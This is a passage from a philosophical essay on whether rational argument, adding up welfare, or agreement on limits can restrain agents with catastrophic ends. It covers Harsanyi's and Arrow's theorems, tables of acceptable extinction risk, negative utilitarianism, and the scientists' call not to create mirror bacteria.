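The man is less coherent than he first appears. Parfit says that the man cares about his pain in the normal way during each Tuesday. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. Like the government that kept switching vaccine plants, he can't keep to his own plans. Part of what seems wrong with him is therefore a fault that we can identify without judging his ends, but a woman who steadily wants humanity to end does not have that fault.

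For this reason, the argument is hard to extend to catastrophe. Most people with catastrophic ends do not base them on anything as arbitrary as the day of the week. A woman who wants humanity to end so that nobody suffers is responding to suffering, which Parfit agrees is very bad. A ruler who does not mind what happens after his death bases his indifference on an event that makes an enormous difference to him.

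Parfit could reply that both of them ignore the value of the good lives that extinction would prevent. Perhaps they do, but then the dispute is about how much those lives matter compared with suffering, or with a ruler's own comfort. The Tuesday example can't settle that dispute, because it shows at most that some ends are irrational, and these may not be among them.

### Being mistaken and being moved

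Even if one of these arguments showed that everyone with catastrophic ends was mistaken, those people might not act differently. Raz describes Annabel, the mother of a two-year-old, who cares only about her career. She feeds the child only when its cries disturb her or when she fears prosecution. Raz thinks she plainly has a reason to feed the child, and to buy food for it, whether or not she cares. He is probably right, but she still won't feed the child when it is quiet and she doesn't fear prosecution.

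Philosophers who expect reason to protect us often assume, without much argument, that a mind that recognises what is worth pursuing will pursue it. According to *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, if there are objective moral facts, a mind vastly cleverer than von Neumann's would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it was really rational, it would then pursue pleasure. But it could realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and still not pursue it, unless "really rational" already means acting on what it knows to be worthwhile.

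Häggström breaks the assumption into three parts. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel such an agent to act on it. The third part is a strong form of moral internalism. The true morality would also have to favour humanity's survival, which some moral theories do not.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and someone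 who wants to kill everyone may be neither.

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make us safe. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and writes excellent papers but feels no inclination to do what she says is right. A strong internalist holds that she does not really judge that she ought to do it, because a sincere judgement would move her. Her behaviour is the same whichever way we describe her. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it had not been sincere.

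Motivation also comes in degrees. Someone might sincerely judge that a weapon is wrong and feel some reluctance to use it, but still use it because he wants victory more. The laboratory director who accepts a small risk of extinction for the sake of a vaccine already thinks extinction is bad, but none of the three arguments establishes how large a risk the vaccine is worth.

A guard against catastrophe has to affect what people do, and where the means of destruction are widespread, it has to affect nearly everyone who has them. Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, there would be a 99% chance of at least one press within ten years. The result is the same if each has a 1% chance of pressing it on purpose. An argument that completely won over 495 of them would still leave a risk of about 5% per decade from the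 other five.

Proof that an end is mistaken could still help indirectly, by settling the doubts of people who were wavering or by giving a government grounds to stop someone committed to that end. But it would work through people who already cared about being right.

People and machines can also change their ends without being shown any mistake. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and is captured by a stronger one that wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if its captive adopts its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive agrees, because agreeing will produce more paperclips. Such a bargain wouldn't work with someone who wants only the end of humanity, because we could offer him nothing he wants except what we are trying to prevent. Torres mentions proposals to use drugs or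 genetic engineering to make people more empathetic. These might change such a person's ends if they worked, but he would have no reason to volunteer.

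## Whether adding up everyone's welfare corrects the choice

A person with dangerous ends is less of a threat if other people's interests determine what he may do. A government could tell the director of the virus laboratory to judge her experiment by the combined welfare of everyone it might affect, regardless of what she wants. This aggregate-welfare approach seems like the obvious remedy for a ruler who risks the world for his own comfort, since he ignores almost everyone else's welfare.

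The pessimist about small accepted risks did not think adding up everyone's welfare would correct the choice. He argued that even a saint who cared about everyone equally would take the risks that bring better phones, because she would add up the pleasure everyone gets from the phones. Whether he is right depends on whose welfare is counted, but it is not obvious that welfare can be added at all.

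### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

Earlier utilitarians mostly took it for granted that the good of a group is the sum of the good of its members. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. They set out three premises:

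1. How good a prospect is for each person follows the axioms of expected utility.
2. How good a prospect is overall follows the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Given these premises, the overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people involved:

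overall value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third premise, that prospects which are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. This still produces a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so helping someone could make things worse overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example of two people. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so a coconut has a utility of 0 for each of them. Compare two arrangements that depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by the third premise the two arrangements are equally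 good. By the second premise, we can value each arrangement by averaging over heads and tails. Giving both people their fruit is therefore worth as much as giving Ann hers alone plus giving Bob his alone.

If we replace the coconuts with death, this step implies that a coin toss that kills both people or neither is no worse than a toss that is certain to kill exactly one. Jones's calculations treated extinction the same way. A sum over the living therefore gives no extra weight to the end of humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths must reject one of the premises or count people who are not yet alive.

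The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second premise leaves no room for fairness. If there is one dose of medicine for two patients, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to Ann, even if it would be equally good for either patient to have it. Under the independence axiom, the coin toss can be no better than giving Ann the dose.

### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, so its premises allow different limits on acceptable risk. Suppose an experiment would raise Ann's utility by 1% and give Bob nothing, but would kill them both if it went wrong. For each of them, death has a utility of 0 and their present life has a utility of 1. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, the break-even risk is about 0.5%. If Ann counts nine times as much as Bob, it is about 0.9%, and if Bob counts nine times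 as much as Ann, it is about 0.1%.

Ann's and Bob's preferences alone can't tell us how to weigh her welfare against his, because each of their utility scales has an arbitrary unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it makes sense only if we can tell when Ann is as well off as Bob. Harsanyi thought we have to make such comparisons even if we lack the facts to support them, much as a gambler has to act as if she assigned probabilities to horses she knows nothing about.

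The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to welfare. If a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, two people with five units of welfare each have a total utility of 4.5, while a person with ten units and a person with none have a total of 3.2. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but adding up utilities gives priority to the worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. With the same curve, each person would also be more cautious about her own life, accepting at most a 29% risk of death to double her welfare, instead of 50%. But for a 1% gain in welfare, the acceptable risk only falls from about 1% to about 0.5%.

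### What rankings alone can't settle

One could try to avoid comparing people's welfare by asking them only to rank the options. Suppose three officials must decide whether to run a dangerous experiment now, delay it for more safety research, or ban it.

- The first prefers running it to waiting, and waiting to a ban.
- The second prefers waiting to a ban, and a ban to running it.
- The third prefers a ban to running it, and running it to waiting, because she fears that a delay would give a rival time to do it in secret.

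Two of the three officials prefer running the experiment to waiting, two prefer waiting to a ban, and two prefer a ban to running it, so each option loses to one of the others. If the officials vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted a method to meet:

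- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three options, no method meets all five conditions. One might give up the last condition and let voters award points, giving the most to their first choice and the fewest to their last. But an official can then help the experiment beat a delay by pretending to rank the delay below a ban.

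Arrow used only rankings because he believed "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him. Sen later showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, unless we can also compare the strength of different people's preferences. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, conclude that using such comparisons is the most promising way to avoid this result.

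Grading the options is another way around Arrow's theorem, as Arrow acknowledged late in life. If each voter calls each option good, acceptable or terrible, and the option with the best median grade wins, the method meets versions of all five conditions. But the voters need to mean the same thing by "terrible", and the median doesn't reflect how bad an option is for the minority. If three of five people grade an experiment good and two grade it terrible, its median grade is good even if the experiment would kill those two.

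People born in the year 3000 cannot submit rankings or grades under any of these methods, so a vote protects them only as far as present voters care about them. A sum of welfare can at least include an estimate of how well their lives would go.

### Adding up the living

Suppose for now that we can compare people's welfare and that we measure it by the number of good years a person has left, so death counts as 0. As with Bostrom's 97%, counting more living people doesn't change the break-even risk if they all share the benefit. For a 1% gain, that risk stays at 0.99%.

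The pessimist is therefore right about benefits that everyone shares but wrong about benefits that go to a few. A selfish ruler who could double his own welfare by endangering everyone should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. If he had to count eight billion people equally, he should accept a risk of no more than one in eight billion. The three-in-a-million risk attributed to Compton would be acceptable for a 1% gain in welfare only if at least 2.4 million people received that gain.

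Maximizing total welfare would also stop the ten countries from adopting their dangerous technology. It therefore prevents some people from gaining at others' expense, but it doesn't prevent everyone now alive from gaining at the expense of later people unless the total includes later people's welfare.

### Permanent and temporary gains

One might expect that counting later people would always reduce the acceptable risk. It does not if they share the benefit. Let V be the value of the whole future, and suppose that an experiment either makes every year of it 1% better or brings immediate extinction with probability x. The experiment is worth running if

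(1 − x) × 1.01V > V

V cancels, so the break-even risk is again 0.99%. Toby Ord makes the general point in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that the discount rate drops out of some comparisons between options that affect the whole future. A higher discount rate shrinks V and a larger population increases it, but neither changes the break-even risk for a permanent proportional gain.

Suppose instead that the experiment makes life 1% better for only 50 years, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with every year equally good. The gain is worth half a year of present welfare, and extinction would eliminate a million years of it, so the break-even risk is five in ten million. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the first 50 years contain most of the value, so the break-even risk is much higher.

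| Pure time preference | Acceptable risk for a permanent 1% gain | Acceptable risk for a 1% gain lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.00005% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 0.99% | 0.77% |

Ord's result holds only if the gain and the danger begin at the same time. If the permanent 1% gain started today but the danger came in 50 years, someone who discounted at 3% would accept a risk of about 4.4%, while someone who didn't discount would still accept only about 1%.

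The table also shows that an agent becomes more cautious by counting future people. Counting eight billion living people instead of one leaves the acceptable risk for a shared 1% gain at 0.99%. Including everyone who will live in the next million years reduces it almost 20,000-fold if the gain is temporary. Someone who cared about future generations for her own reasons could reach the lower figure without any theory about adding up people's welfare.

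Whether a benefit is permanent therefore matters a great deal. The pessimist thinks that benefits tend to grow, and points out that the discovery of gravity has helped us more than it helped people in the seventeenth century. But if Newton had not made the discovery, somebody else would probably have made it within a few decades. His work gave the world an earlier start, as most inventions do. If an experiment brings a cure forward by 50 years, its benefit is the good the cure does in those 50 years, plus the good that comes from speeding up any later discoveries.

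On this reckoning, even a 1% gain for everyone in the world for 50 years would not justify Compton's three-in-a-million risk. The gain would have to be 6%, or last 300 years. Some benefits may be permanent, such as a better constitution that nobody later replaces, or a choice that people get only once. For these, counting future people's welfare offers little protection. An agent who counted every future person equally would approve a 0.9% risk of extinction in return for a permanent 1% gain, and would do so 100 times in a row. If humanity survived all 100 gambles, welfare would be 2.7 times its present level, but the chance of surviving them would be only 40%.

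### Three views of one gamble

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle whether to count future people, because it assumes that the same people exist however the gamble turns out. Philosophers hold several views about cases where the number of people varies. The person-affecting view leaves out people whose existence depends on the choice, the total view includes them, and the average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of all the people who ever live.

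One argument for the average view uses another of Harsanyi's ideas, an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone. If she is certain to be someone, she gains nothing from the existence of extra people, so she wants the average life to be as good as possible. Some people also favour the average view because the total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives of ten billion people are, the total view implies that some much larger population, whose lives are barely worth living, would be better.

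To compare the three views, suppose 100 billion people lived before us. Eight billion people are alive now, each with 40 good years behind them and 40 ahead. If humanity survives, the population will stay at eight billion for a million years, and each of the 100 trillion people still to be born will have 80 good years. An experiment would make the remaining years of everyone now alive 1% better, but it might kill them all immediately.

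| View | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 9,900 in a million |
| Total view | 0.4 in a million |
| Average view, if past people had 30 good years each | 0.65 in a million |
| Average view, if past people had 80 good years each | 11 in a million |
| Average view, if past people had 90 good years each | any risk |

The average view supports nearly as much caution as the total view if life used to be much worse, because extinction would then leave a history made up mostly of poor lives. But if past lives were slightly better than future ones will be, each new generation lowers the average, and the average view implies that extinction would be good. It seems absurd that our duty to prevent extinction should depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

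The person-affecting view has a similar weakness. If the experiment's only possible harm were making everyone infertile, a person-affecting calculation based on good years of life would permit any level of risk. So would the average view, if past lives were as good as future ones. The total view would still permit a risk of only 0.4 in a million. For an agent whose ends do not already include posterity, the total view therefore adds more protection against small risks of extinction than the other aggregate-welfare views do. However, it can permit far greater risks when the potential benefit is large.

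### When the sum favours catastrophe

Adding up everyone's welfare need not lead us to choose survival. Karl Popper proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some suffering is certain if humanity survives, so someone who counts only suffering must conclude that the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought that using it would obviously be wicked.

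Smart argued that Popper's other principles, against tyranny and intolerance, would not stop the ruler. Tyranny is bad, he said, because it leads to misery in the long run, and after the explosion there would be no long run. He thought ordinary utilitarians were in a better position, because they can count the happiness that the weapon would prevent.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that the total view is at least as vulnerable. If suffering will outweigh happiness in the future, the total view also clearly favours a painless end. But it can favour killing everyone even if our future would be good. Suppose that humanity's future contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and that someone can painlessly kill us all and create other beings whose future contains 300 units of happiness and 150 of suffering. The total would rise from 80 to 150, so the total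 view favours the replacement, while someone who counted only suffering would refuse because suffering would rise from 20 to 150.

The pessimist similarly thought that if we didn't discount the future, and later generations could get more out of the same resources, we might all be obliged to kill ourselves to make room for them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares utilitarianism with the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips. A utilitarian with enough power could find a better use for the atoms in our bodies, such as "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. For this reason, he calls utilitarianism "omnicidal" in theory.

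The problem remains when the outcome is uncertain. If the replacements would have 1,000 times as much welfare as we would, the break-even formula implies that, on the total view, we should accept a 99.9% risk that the attempt leaves nobody alive at all. On the same view, it would be wrong to take even a one-in-a-million risk of that outcome for 50 years of slightly better lives.

Some utilitarians accept the replacement of humanity in principle. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a sky in which every twinkling light is a blissful robot, and thinks humanity should give way to happier successors. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. If people chose to have fewer children and left the world to successors they admired, many of us might regard that as humanity's achievement. But on the total view, even a violent replacement is permissible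 in principle if it produces more total welfare.

A defender of the total view can reply that nobody could be confident that killing everyone would produce the best result. The replacements might fail to appear or might suffer terribly, and people who discovered the plan would try to stop it. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians have similar defences. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering without human help, and even if all animals died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. He also doubts that extinction without replacement would be easier to bring about than extinction with it. These are good practical reasons for either kind of utilitarian not to try, but they depend on what people know and can do, so better technology could weaken them.

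Utilitarians could also train themselves never to consider killing everyone, because people who calculate in each case tend to make mistakes and lose others' trust. Knutsson objects that killing everyone might still be the right act by their own theory, and that a president or dictator might do best to keep an exception for enormous stakes. His objection is sound as a criticism of the theory. But for the rest of us, whether the president would kill everyone matters more than whether the act is right by her theory, and we would be safer if she had no such exception. As a utilitarian, she would decide whether to give it up by asking, again, what maximises welfare.

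Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and compares it to a police officer shooting an attacker. The comparison seems weak, because the officer shoots the person who threatens others, while Smart's ruler kills the people he means to spare from suffering. Putting down an injured animal is a closer comparison, but people, unlike animals, can be asked for their consent, and most would refuse.

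Carlsmith thinks their refusal is itself a reason not to kill them. He proposes giving some weight to what other agents want, even when their values differ from ours, and respecting boundaries such as their bodies and property. He does not think we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, since that would mean helping sadists. His proposal would rule out most schemes for replacing humanity, but it is hard to fit into a sum of welfare. A large enough population of happy successors would outweigh eight billion refusals if each had finite weight, and treating the refusals as an absolute barrier would mean that the choice no longer depends on the sum.

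### Who has to care about the sum

Even if the sum gave the right answer in every case, an agent might not care about it. Harsanyi said that comparisons between people are unavoidable for someone whose choices meet "certain simple postulates of rationality and impartiality". A selfish ruler can meet the rationality postulates and reject impartiality. He can follow the proof and agree that his gamble is bad overall, but this gives him no instrumental reason to refuse it unless he wants things to go well overall. Similarly, Ann may care only about her own apple without violating any axiom that applies to her.

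Other people can give a decision-maker a reason to consider total welfare by punishing him for ignoring it or refusing to put him in charge of anything dangerous. Maximising total welfare is then a rule that people impose on decision-makers, and they need their own reasons to impose it. They must also decide what the rule says, and even people who sincerely want to maximise everyone's welfare disagree about that.

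Counting animals makes the disagreement worse. Knutsson reports that the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave beef cattle 6 and Shields gave them 2. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and Shields gave them −7. They disagreed most about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated at 3 and Shields at −8. Chickens far outnumber cattle, so if animals count equally with people, whether the present world has a positive total may depend partly on which expert is right about chickens.

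Suppose a government ordered its laboratories to maximise everyone's welfare, and each director could run an experiment that would make life 1% better for everyone now alive. Three directors could all follow this order and still make different choices. A director who counted only the living could approve the experiment at a 0.9% risk of extinction. One who held the total view, and expected humanity to last a million years, would refuse it even at a risk of one in a million. One who counted only suffering might prefer extinction because it would prevent future suffering.

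## Agreement on limits without agreement on values

The three laboratory directors disagree about what makes the world better, but they might still agree that nobody should do certain things. Under the pragmatic approach, people agree on limits on action, or on procedures for deciding, without first settling whose ends are right. How well this could protect humanity depends partly on how much people's ends differ.

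### What people think about extinction

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much bigger, because only extinction would rule out recovery.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a version of this question to 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes, and 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they saw a bigger difference between 80% and 100% than between no catastrophe and 80%. It includes only those who had ranked no catastrophe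 best and extinction worst, as most did.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
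| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims, and that losing 80% of humanity is already terrible. Fewer people die in the sterility version, so the loss of the future stands out more, although the American result for that version could be due to chance. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the percentages, but participants may also have inferred from it which answer the researchers expected.

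The same team collected the American and student samples as replications. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked whether extinction would be good, bad or neither, but did not repeat the comparison. Of 185 Americans, 69% said it would be bad and 6.5% said good. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 70% and 9%.

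When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, prevention came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% before prevention deserved to come first. Giving some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no effect on how they ranked prevention. They may already have been weighing probabilities against stakes, or their priorities may not have come from such a calculation.

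These differences matter for only some decisions. Suppose a government can either cut the chance of a disaster that kills 80% of people by two percentage points or cut the chance of extinction by one. With eight billion people alive, the first option prevents 128 million expected deaths and the second 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first, and someone who finds extinction uniquely bad will probably choose the second. But each will oppose a project that raises both risks and brings little benefit.

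### Reasons for letting humanity end

The few who think extinction would be good include people with considered reasons. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a forum post whose writer does not endorse the conclusion, lists six:

- Coming into existence harms a person, as the philosopher David Benatar argues, so preventing extinction allows harm to trillions.
- Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
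- Future technology could create suffering on an astronomical scale.
- Future weapons could destroy other planets that have life on them.
- Humanity is ruining the natural world.
- Humanity deserves to end because of slavery, the Holocaust and other atrocities.

People who accept one of these reasons may have to reject another. If suffering is what matters, for example, it is hard to see why wild nature should flourish, since wild animals suffer too.

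Accepting a suffering-focused view also does not commit anyone to causing extinction. Readers who replied to the post pointed out that most people with such views do not endorse it. Conflict and carelessly built AI could lead to extinction or enormous suffering, so people worried about suffering also have reason to oppose them. They might therefore support a ban on a dangerous technology alongside people who want humanity to last for a million years.

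### Agreeing for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could remain just and stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. His answer, developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same principles of justice for its own reasons. For example, a believer may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

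Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that both sides keep only because neither is strong enough to win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true religion, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it gained the upper hand. Agreements about weapons can have the same weakness. A government that accepts a ban only because it fears retaliation may drop it after building a good missile shield, while one that thinks the weapon is wrong still has a reason to comply. But Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a constitution and about citizens willing to offer each other fair terms. He did not claim that every government or fanatic could join the consensus.

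In a 1995 article on incompletely theorised agreements, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges with different theories of law can often agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest reason for the decision, if they don't try to settle deeper questions. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered plant for different reasons. Some may think it has value in itself, others that an ecosystem depends on it or that it may contain a useful drug.

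Such agreements are easier to reach than Rawls's consensus, but they may not extend to new cases. If chemists learn to make the drug without the plant, some of the plant's defenders will no longer have a reason to protect it. Sunstein also noted that people may agree on an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires. A director who thinks a 0.9% risk is reasonable and one who refuses a one-in-a-million risk can both sign a declaration against unreasonable risks to humanity. They are less likely to misunderstand each other if they agree to ban a particular experiment.

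In environmental ethics, Bryan Norton went further and predicted agreement. According to his convergence hypothesis, set out in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), people who value nature only for its benefits to humans will tend to support the same policies as people who value it for its own sake, provided the first group takes a broad and long enough view of human interests. This is because future people will depend on healthy ecosystems in many ways. The hypothesis is empirical and could be false, for instance if humans could live well without most other species. It clearly fails for someone who thinks nature would be best off without us, though even she would probably agree with everyone else about a danger that threatened forests as well as people.

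### Roast pork and the revision of ends

In all three accounts, people can keep the ends they started with. The American philosopher John Dewey thought they should be ready to revise them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's comic tale of how people discovered roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the pigs, burn their fingers, lick their fingers and enjoy the taste. From then on, they build houses just to burn them down with pigs inside. Dewey remarks that this would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means.

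A decision theorist could reply that people who value houses will not burn them for pork, because their utilities already include the value of the houses. But this assumes people know beforehand how much they value everything. Dewey thought we often find out what an end is worth to us only when we learn what it would take to achieve it.

Two governments that both want an island may bargain and agree to split it, but each will still want the other half. In the process Dewey describes, they might instead realise that holding the island would take an army that neither wants to live under. Both might then give up the idea, and neither would have a reason to cheat. However, revising ends does not always make them safer. A government that builds a weapon only to deter an attack may find other uses for it and come to want it for those.

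### Parliaments and trades

A procedure can help people act together even when their ends still differ. Nick Bostrom, in work with Toby Ord, proposed the moral parliament in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. A group could use the same method by giving each view seats in proportion to its number of supporters.

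Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore the others. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Suppose 60 delegates care mainly about future generations and 40 care only about people now alive. The 60 badly want to ban a risky experiment and mildly prefer a seed vault to a new hospital. The 40 badly want the hospital and mildly prefer to allow the experiment. If the 60 thought they were certain to win, they would take both the ban and the vault. If they thought they had only a 60% chance on each question, they would give up the vault to secure the ban.

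In moral trade, which Ord described in a 2015 paper, people with different moral views exchange favours so that each side thinks the world is better as a result. For example, suppose that one foundation cares about humanity's survival and owns a farm that keeps hens in cages. Another cares about animal suffering and runs a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to make vaccines for livestock. Each scores the possible changes by its own values:

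| Change | Survival foundation | Animal foundation |
|---|---|---|
| The farm stops using cages | −2 | +10 |
| The laboratory closes | +12 | −3 |
| Both | +10 | +7 |

Neither would make its change alone, but both gain if they make the changes together. They don't have to agree about hens or posterity, and they don't need a common unit, since each compares only the numbers in its own column. But each must be able to check that the other has kept the deal. The animal foundation might also open a second laboratory just so that someone will pay to close it. To prevent this, the two would have to agree on what each would have done without a deal.

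### The call not to create mirror life

One recent attempt to set a limit concerns mirror life, before anyone has made it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) urged scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems and many of the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check recognise molecules partly by their shape, so bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water and keep infecting people, animals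 and plants. Most existing antibiotics would probably not work on them.

The dangers of mirror life are partly uncertain. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that simulations support the worry about antibiotics, but the evidence on immune systems is weaker. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady has proposed experiments that could test the danger without bringing anyone closer to creating mirror life.

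The 38 signatories included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists, security experts and people who had wanted to build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. It is simpler to suppose that they still wanted knowledge and new medicines but had learned that a mirror cell was a terrible way to get them, though Dewey might have seen this as a revision of ends.

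The signatories gave several reasons for their call, and a reader need only accept one of them to support it. A doctor may support it because of the infections, a farmer because of the threat to crops, and a general because terrorists might use the bacteria. Someone who would be glad to see humans disappear for nature's sake should also oppose mirror bacteria, because the bacteria could devastate the natural world.

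The limit also requires giving up very little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror bacteria could be used to produce mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly, but that chemists may be able to make enough of these drugs without the bacteria. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop work on the drugs.

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal at Asilomar in California. Later that year, two of the original signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders have ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, that called for clear red lines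 and suggested a global forum to define them.

But as of February 2026 no moratorium was in force, and Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even a narrow one. In July, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reported that prevention was still proving difficult.

People disagree more about the details than about the general aim. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, though he could accept them if nobody ever put them into a cell.

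Even the general aim may have less support than its advocates suggest. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, describe an October 2025 workshop with about 125 participants, many of them biosafety officers and other professionals who oversee research. In a live poll, 27% wanted a prohibition at this stage on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure. The paper still lists opposition to such work among the workshop's points of consensus. Some participants may have changed their minds during the day, or they may have objected more to a formal ban than to restraint. Far more of them, 80%, thought governments should already be considering regulation. Participants also proposed "evidence gates", scientific milestones such as a mirror ribosome that would trigger a review before anyone went further.

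### The example of 1975

The 2025 appeal came from a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After the earlier meeting, scientists resumed most of the research they had paused. They could hardly have given up the technique for good, because it promised new medicines and much basic knowledge they couldn't get any other way. The appeal about mirror life has no end date, but scientists would give up much less by following it, because the technology is at least a decade away and few careers depend on it.

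Critics have since complained that the 1975 meeting left the public out. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a more direct part through a citizens' review board that considered the research at Harvard and MIT, and the city passed its own strict laboratory rules. According to Gillum and colleagues, the biotechnology company Biogen later chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because its rules were clear and stable, and the city became the world's leading centre for the industry. Its two famous universities must have helped too, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

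### When a limit holds

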